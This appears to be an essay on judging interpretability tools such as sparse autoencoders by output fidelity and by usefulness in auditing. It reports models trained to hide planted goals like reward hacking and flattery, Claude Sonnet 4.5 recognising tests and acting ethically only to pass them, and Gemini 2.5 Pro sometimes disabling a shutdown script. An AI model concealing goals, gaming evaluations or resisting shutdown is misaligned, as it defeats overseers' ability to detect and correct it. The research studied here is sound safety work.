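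Whether people need to understand an explanation depends on its purpose. In science, understanding may be the whole aim. Mario Krenn, who studies the use of AI in physics, expects computers to find solutions that physicists can't follow, and calls this the "dystopia of future science", according to Newsroom America's *MIT Technology Review Explores Whether Humans Can Understand What AI Learns* (2026). He hopes other tools, perhaps also based on AI, will break such solutions into manageable pieces.

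People can also learn new concepts to understand a network. Been Kim of Google DeepMind had chess grandmasters study ideas from the chess program AlphaZero by solving puzzles, without any verbal explanation. They got better at the puzzles, and their comments suggested that they understood some of the ideas explicitly, though it was hard to tell how completely. A test that used only the vocabulary they already had might have wrongly classed those ideas as impossible to understand. But the grandmasters were some of the world's best players, and most people may not be able to learn the same ideas.

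An engineer who wants to know whether a model is safe to release may not need to follow every step of the explanation if an AI system can read it and report reliably on what it finds. The engineer then has to decide whether to trust the report, and how plausible it sounds is no better a guide than how plausible the explanation sounds. The engineer can test the AI system by planting a known fault in a network and seeing whether the system finds it.

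## Whether the explanation helps to detect misbehaviour

An engineer can plant a fault so rare that an explanation of the network could omit it and lose almost nothing in output fidelity. Suppose an explanation is exactly right except on one token in a million, where it is wrong by 10 nats. That is a huge error. If the network gives a harmful token a probability of 90%, the explanation gives it about 0.004%. But the average loss rises by only

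10 × 1/1,000,000 = 0.00001 nats

If the baseline loss is 5 nats above the original loss, loss recovered falls by 0.0002 percentage points. An explanation that met the disputed 99% standard could omit 5,000 faults like this one.

Misbehaviour may well be rare in the texts that researchers use to score explanations. A model that writes insecure code only for one particular customer, for example, would act normally on almost all of them. Methods that minimise average error could then leave out the mechanism that produces the insecure code, just as ARC's short explanations might leave out scheming.

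### Scoring the worst cases

One could score an explanation by its largest error instead of its average. An explanation that was never off by more than 0.1 nats on any input could not have omitted the fault. But nobody can check every input. Checking a sample of 3 million tokens is practical, and the sample has a 95% chance of including at least one instance of a case that occurs once in a million tokens. However, a fault triggered by a secret phrase may never appear in ordinary text, and a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens allows about 3 × 10²³ five-token phrases.

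A compromise is to average the error over only the tokens where the explanation does worst. Suppose the explanation is off by 0.1 nats on every token except those affected by the fault. Over the worst 1% of tokens, the average error is then 0.101 nats, hardly more than the overall average. Over the worst 0.001%, the fault accounts for a tenth of the tokens, and the average is 0.1 × 10 + 0.9 × 0.1 = 1.09 nats, which is easy to notice. So the method works only if the researcher averages over a small enough share of tokens. A real explanation's errors would also vary, and large errors on misspelt names or random strings could easily obscure the one that matters.

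Scores for single inputs are probably more useful for finding faults than for grading explanations. A researcher can sort texts by how much the explanation changes the network's outputs, then read those with the largest changes. Chan and colleagues did something similar when they looked into what their account of induction heads failed to recover, and they discovered behaviour they had overlooked. A search algorithm could look for texts with even larger errors, but it may well return gibberish, on which an explanation can fail for uninteresting reasons.

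Even an explanation that correctly predicts the network's output on every input might not expose misbehaviour, because someone would still have to notice the few features responsible for it.

### Finding planted behaviour

A more direct standard is whether an explanation helps someone find misbehaviour. Researchers test this on a task with a known answer, such as discovering a goal they have trained into a model, and compare the results with those of simpler tools. The comparison is essential because an investigator might discover the goal just by talking to the model.

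In 2025, Anthropic ran a well-known test of this kind, which it called an auditing game. Its researchers trained a model to pursue and conceal a goal related to reward hacking, which means earning high marks in training without doing what the designers wanted. Four teams who didn't know the goal then investigated the model, and three found it, according to Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) in *AuditBench*.

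That is encouraging, but it is less clear how much the tools for reading the model's internals contributed. Marks, who led the study, later said that semantic search, which finds texts by their meaning, was a good baseline in the game. He concluded that understanding a model's training data without interpretability is easier than he had realised. An SAE therefore has to beat semantic search when the auditor has the training data, though an outside auditor may not have it.

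Four teams are also too few to compare many tools, and nobody can play the game again once they know the answer. Sheshadri and colleagues therefore used an AI agent as the investigator, as earlier researchers at Anthropic had done, and tested it on many more models. They trained each model, a version of Llama 3.3 70B, to show one of 14 behaviours, such as flattering users, favouring Russia's interests in policy discussions, or faking solutions to impossible programming problems. They used two methods to train in each behaviour and two to train the models not to confess to it, which gave 56 models. The agent questioned a model, then made ten guesses about its behaviour, and succeeded if any guess was right. It made 16 attempts on each model with each set of tools.

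| What the agent had in addition to ordinary chat | Success rate |
| --- | --- |
| Nothing | 35.5% |
| Raw text for the model to continue, written by a helper model | 58.0% |
| Prompts from a helper model that make the model write the user's next message | 53.2% |
| Openings from a helper model that the model must use for its answers | 51.6% |
| Summaries of conversations run by another auditing tool, Petri | 30.9% |
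| Steering the model's activations towards honesty | 22.3% |

The three best tools used only the model's inputs and outputs. They depended heavily on the helper model, since the agent did no better than with ordinary chat when it wrote the same kinds of prompts itself. SAEs gave little benefit overall. Steering towards honesty did harm because the steered models often admitted to faults they didn't have, so the agent pursued false leads.

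SAEs did help in some cases. One model was sceptical of AI regulation, but only when it discussed specific laws. The agent discovered this in 1 of 16 attempts with ordinary chat and in 8 of 16 with SAE features, which pointed it towards AI policy. But it succeeded in 15 of 16 attempts with each of two tools that did not use the model's internals.

The SAE's features also contained evidence that the agent failed to use. In the model that faked solutions to programming problems, one feature was about the input and output formats of competitive programming problems, but the agent asked general questions about puzzles and code and missed the behaviour. Sheshadri and colleagues call this a tool-to-agent gap. An explanation's usefulness, like its understandability, therefore depends on the reader. A better investigator might have succeeded with the same features, so a poor result is stronger evidence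 against the SAE as a tool for this agent than against the accuracy of its features.

### Detecting harmful requests

In 2025, Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues at Google DeepMind tested SAEs on a task people already cared about, recognising when a user wants help with something harmful. They trained ordinary linear probes on the whole activations of Gemma 2 9B, and SAE probes on only one or a few of the SAE's features. They expected the SAE probes to work better on unfamiliar prompts, because a probe limited to a few features should be less likely to rely on accidental differences in the training data.

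They used 4,046 prompts for training and 3,850 of a different kind for the main test. Some of the harmful prompts included jailbreaks, which are attempts to get around a model's safety training. The jailbreaks in the test had not appeared in the training prompts. Other prompts looked harmful but weren't. For example, some test prompts quoted a harmful request but only asked the model to list synonyms for its key words.

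The linear probe was almost perfect, even on the unfamiliar prompts. A probe with a single SAE feature couldn't fit the training data. A probe with about 20 features did well on prompts like those in training but clearly worse on the unfamiliar ones, the opposite of what the team had predicted. Training the SAEs further on chat data closed about half of the gap.

The team also trained linear probes on the SAE's reconstructions of the activations. These probes did significantly worse on unfamiliar prompts than probes trained on the original activations, which suggests the SAE had discarded information about harmful intent. Loss recovered would probably not reveal this, because few texts contain disguised harmful requests and the information may matter for only a few tokens in each.

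SAEs did help the team notice that the harmful and harmless training prompts differed in irrelevant ways, such as whether they ended in brackets. The team removed these differences before the comparison. Removing them may have favoured the linear probe, which might otherwise have relied on them.

Marks argued that the experiment was a poor test of SAEs. Even an SAE that split activations perfectly into understandable concepts might not give better probes, because harmful intent might not depend on only a few of those concepts. Another commenter added that a model's own concept might differ slightly from the one in the researchers' labels. An SAE that found the model's concept would then describe the model correctly but perform worse than a probe trained on the labels. Neel Nanda, one of the researchers, replied that he would have accepted results close to the linear probe's, but that such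 a large gap was a bad sign whether the SAE had missed the concept or the model didn't have it.

Both sides have a point, because they are judging different things. The result is good evidence for using a linear probe to detect harmful requests when labelled examples are available, but weaker evidence that the SAE's features misrepresent how Gemma works.

Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025) got similar results in a larger study, *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* They compared SAE probes with five other kinds of classifier on 113 tasks, such as judging whether a headline had appeared on a newspaper's front page. For each task, they used held-out data to choose the best of the other classifiers, then chose again with SAE probes among the options. The change in test performance measured what SAEs would add for someone who already had the other methods. They found no advantage, even under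 difficult conditions such as scarce data or wrong labels.

SAE probes that used only the last token of a text beat the baselines on 2.2% of tasks. When the probes could use the whole text, they won on 19.6%, but this comparison was unfair because the baselines still used only the last token. Against a baseline that could also use the whole text, the SAE probes won on 8.7%.

### Steering a model with its features

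Someone who finds misbehaviour may also want to change it, so researchers test whether SAE features can control a model. In AxBench, a benchmark that Zhengxuan Wu and colleagues introduced in 2025, a method has to make a model bring a given concept, such as baseball, into its answers to unrelated instructions. Another language model rates each answer 0, 1 or 2 for fluency, for following the instruction and for including the concept. The overall score is the harmonic mean of the three:

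score = 3 / (1/fluency + 1/instruction + 1/concept)

A fluent, relevant answer that works in baseball awkwardly might get 2, 2 and 1, for a score of 1.5. An answer that never mentions baseball gets 0, however good the rest is. Wu and colleagues found that SAEs did worse than several simple methods, and that asking the model to include the concept worked much better than anything else.

Jørgensen and Hansen (2026), in *Steering LLMs?*, argue that this result was partly due to bad labels. The original test used feature descriptions written by language models. If a feature for "sports statistics" is labelled "baseball", steering with it will fail even if the feature is good. Jørgensen and Hansen instead labelled features by matching them to the tags that people had put on posts in 11 Stack Exchange forums. They selected the 50 best matches in each forum and chose the steering strength separately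 for each feature, instead of using one strength for all. On several forums, SAEs then scored about as well as LoRA, a lightweight form of fine-tuning. SAEs still did worse than prompting.

The comparison with LoRA is not entirely fair, because LoRA's score came from the original benchmark, which used different concepts. Some of the new concepts seem to have been easier, since prompting also did better on them. But Jørgensen and Hansen point out that SAEs nearly caught up with prompting on the rating for including the concept, which easier concepts alone wouldn't explain. So the labels probably did matter, and the features' original AxBench scores were probably too low. When selecting features, they filtered for those that affect the output, but removing this filter made little difference. A feature whose activity matched a tag therefore usually had the expected effect on the model's answers,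 which is some evidence that these labels describe more than a correlation.

### Does output fidelity predict usefulness?

If explanations with higher output fidelity were reliably more useful, researchers could use the quick fidelity score and skip the slower tests. In *SAEBench*, Karvonen, Rager and colleagues (2025) examined this by training more than 200 SAEs of seven designs and scoring them on eight measures. These included loss recovered, how well a single feature could stand in for a concept, and whether researchers could change one fact in a model without disturbing related ones. For example, they might try to make the model output Japan as the country Paris is in, but still output French as the language spoken there.

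They found that loss recovered did not reliably predict the other scores. At high sparsity, the Matryoshka SAE ranked fifth of the seven designs on loss recovered but first on five of the eight measures. It learns general and specific concepts at the same time, which seems to prevent a common problem, feature absorption. In an ordinary SAE, a feature for words that start with S might be active on 95% of those words and inactive on the rest, because more specific features activate on them instead. The reconstruction can still be excellent, but someone who trusted the feature's label would be wrong about the remaining 5%.

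Increasing the size of the dictionary had a similar effect. Larger SAEs generally recovered more of the loss and had features that were easier to describe, but in most designs they also showed more absorption. The oldest design, however, recovered the least loss and also did worse than the others on most measures. Loss recovered therefore seems useful for identifying a poor SAE but not for choosing among good ones. Karvonen and colleagues call the trade-off between sparsity and fidelity "necessary but not sufficient" for evaluating SAEs.

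Kantamneni and Engels reached a similar conclusion in *Takeaways From Our Recent Work on SAE Probing*. Newer SAE designs reconstructed activations better and raised the network's loss less at the same sparsity, but any improvement in the probes built on them was marginal and not statistically significant.

These findings depend on the other measures being good, and some are not. In *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?*, Chanin (2026), who had worked on SAEBench, audited six of its evaluations. He repeated each one on the same SAE with different random seeds, tracked the scores as SAEs trained, and tested several of the measures on artificial data whose true features were known.

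Two measures did badly. Spurious correlation removal tests whether deleting a few features can remove an unwanted association from a classifier, such as one between gender and profession. Targeted probe perturbation tests whether deleting the features for one category leaves other categories alone. When Chanin deleted 500 features, both scores fell during training, as if training made the SAEs worse. When he deleted 10 features and used artificial data, spurious correlation removal ranked 11 of 35 trained SAEs above one he had built to be perfect. In the same test, targeted probe perturbation scores had essentially no correlation with how well an SAE's features matched the true ones.

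These two are among the five measures on which the Matryoshka SAE did best. That leaves three, including absorption, which Chanin didn't audit. Even if fidelity predicted usefulness perfectly, noisy measures of usefulness would make the rankings disagree, so some of the disagreement in *SAEBench* may come from the measures rather than the SAEs.

When Chanin compared closely related Matryoshka SAEs, only 7 of 34 scores reliably distinguished them. Four of those 7 measured reconstruction, and squared error was the steadiest of all. This helps to explain why researchers keep optimising fidelity even though they doubt its importance, since most alternatives don't show the effects of small changes as clearly. Chanin's most reliable alternative was a version of the probing test that used 113 datasets instead of 5, so more data might make up for some of the unreliability.

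### Useful tools or full understanding

Google DeepMind's interpretability team responded to such results by changing its goals. In December 2025, it argued in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* that researchers should measure progress on proxy tasks, which they can test today and which stand in for a goal that matters for safety. A task is a good proxy only if success would convince the researchers that they had come closer to the goal. The team regretted spending much of 2024 improving SAE reconstructions, because although a perfect reconstruction would have been very valuable, nobody knew how much a somewhat smaller error would help.

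The team's main example concerns Claude Sonnet 4.5, whose rate of misaligned behaviour on Anthropic's existing tests had unexpectedly dropped to 0%. The model had become better at recognising tests and was choosing the most ethical action to pass them. When researchers subtracted a direction in its activations associated with this recognition, the rate rose to about 8%. *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability* (Nanda, 2025) emphasised that this simple method had worked better than more complex ones.

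In another case, DeepMind's team investigated why Gemini 2.5 Pro sometimes disabled a script that would have shut it down before it finished a set of maths problems. Its written reasoning suggested that it was confused about whether to finish the problems or allow the shutdown. When the team told it that shutdown took priority over everything else, it always complied, so they didn't need to look at its activations.

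Leo Gao, who defends the aim of full understanding, thinks that such methods may fail when it matters most. He compares them to debugging a program by printing a few values at a time. Each experiment gives only a little information, and the overall picture can be misleading. Someone with a debugger can look at the program's state directly and may find that many of their assumptions were false. He expects understanding to be especially valuable when behaviour alone can't settle a question, such as whether a model is scheming.

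Marks gives a good example of such a pair. One model tells people what it believes is correct, while the other tells them what they will believe is correct. The two give the same answers wherever people's beliefs match the model's, so training on those questions can't separate them. A commenter doubted that this problem would arise in practice if researchers put as much effort into collecting better data as into interpretability. That may be true for ordinary questions, but it seems less likely for questions that no person can answer, because someone would have to know which answers to label as correct.

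Changing the prompt and observing Gemini's behaviour was enough to distinguish between the hypotheses about it. In the Claude case, behavioural tests had given the wrong impression, and only a change to the model's internals corrected it, which supports Gao's view. But the researchers needed only one direction, not a full account of the network, which supports DeepMind's. Approximate knowledge of a model's internals can evidently distinguish between some hypotheses that ordinary tests can't.

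Gao also expects future AI systems to be very different from current ones, and thinks that people who know why a safety method works are more likely to notice when it is about to stop working. DeepMind's team agrees that some researchers should pursue more basic questions, but thinks too many already do, because such work is more attractive. *The Pragmatic Interpretability Trap* warns of the opposite danger. If interpretability methods must always beat methods that use fewer resources and don't examine a model's internals, the research that survives will be whatever passed that test, whether or not it produced any understanding.

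Gao wants stricter tests of whether explanations are right, while DeepMind's team wants tests of whether they help. Output fidelity alone can't settle this disagreement, because the choice depends partly on how soon dangerous systems arrive and how similar they are to current ones, and no score for an explanation can measure either.

### From planted behaviour to real misbehaviour

Usefulness has weaknesses as a standard too. Researchers usually plant the behaviour they test for so that they know the right answer, and how they plant it can greatly affect the results. Sheshadri and colleagues planted each behaviour by training models either on documents that described the behaviour or on conversations that demonstrated it. They also tried two methods of training the models not to confess. Averaged across tools, the agent succeeded 51.3% of the time on the easiest combination and 22.2% on the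 hardest.

Tools that read or altered activations raised the average success rate from 40.2% to 46.9% on the easiest models, but lowered it by about 3.5 percentage points on models trained with the stronger method against confessing. The drop is surprising because that training only taught the models what to say and didn't train them to hide anything from tools that read activations. One might also have expected those tools to help most when a model refuses to talk.

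Nobody knows which of these models most resembles one that develops a bad goal by itself. Short, narrow training tends to change a small part of a model in ways that researchers can easily read, so planted behaviour may be easier to find than a tendency that forms gradually during ordinary training. Sheshadri and colleagues recommend testing tools on many kinds of models, which should at least keep researchers from choosing a tool that works on only one kind.

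A method can also succeed at a task without explaining anything. DeepMind's linear probe detects harmful requests, but it doesn't show what Gemma does with that information. A wrong description of a feature might lead an investigator to ask the right question, while a correct account of how a model adds numbers would be useless for finding a hidden loyalty. It therefore makes sense to choose tools by how useful they are, but usefulness is a poor test of whether an explanation is true.

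Detection scores are usually averages too, so they can hide the same kind of rare failure as average loss. Suppose a detector catches every harmful conversation and wrongly flags only 0.1% of harmless ones. If one conversation in a million is harmful, it will flag about 1,000 harmless conversations for each harmful one. The same detector would look nearly perfect on a test in which half the conversations were harmful.

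Finally, a detector may stop working when models change. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* gives the example of a lie detector that only recognises explicit thoughts such as "I should lie now". It could get a perfect score on a benchmark and still miss a model that deceives people without putting the plan into words. The paper proposes that researchers keep looking for ways in which the task could differ from the real goal, and change the task when they find one. To do that well, researchers need some idea of why their detector works, which they could get by testing what it responds to inside the model.
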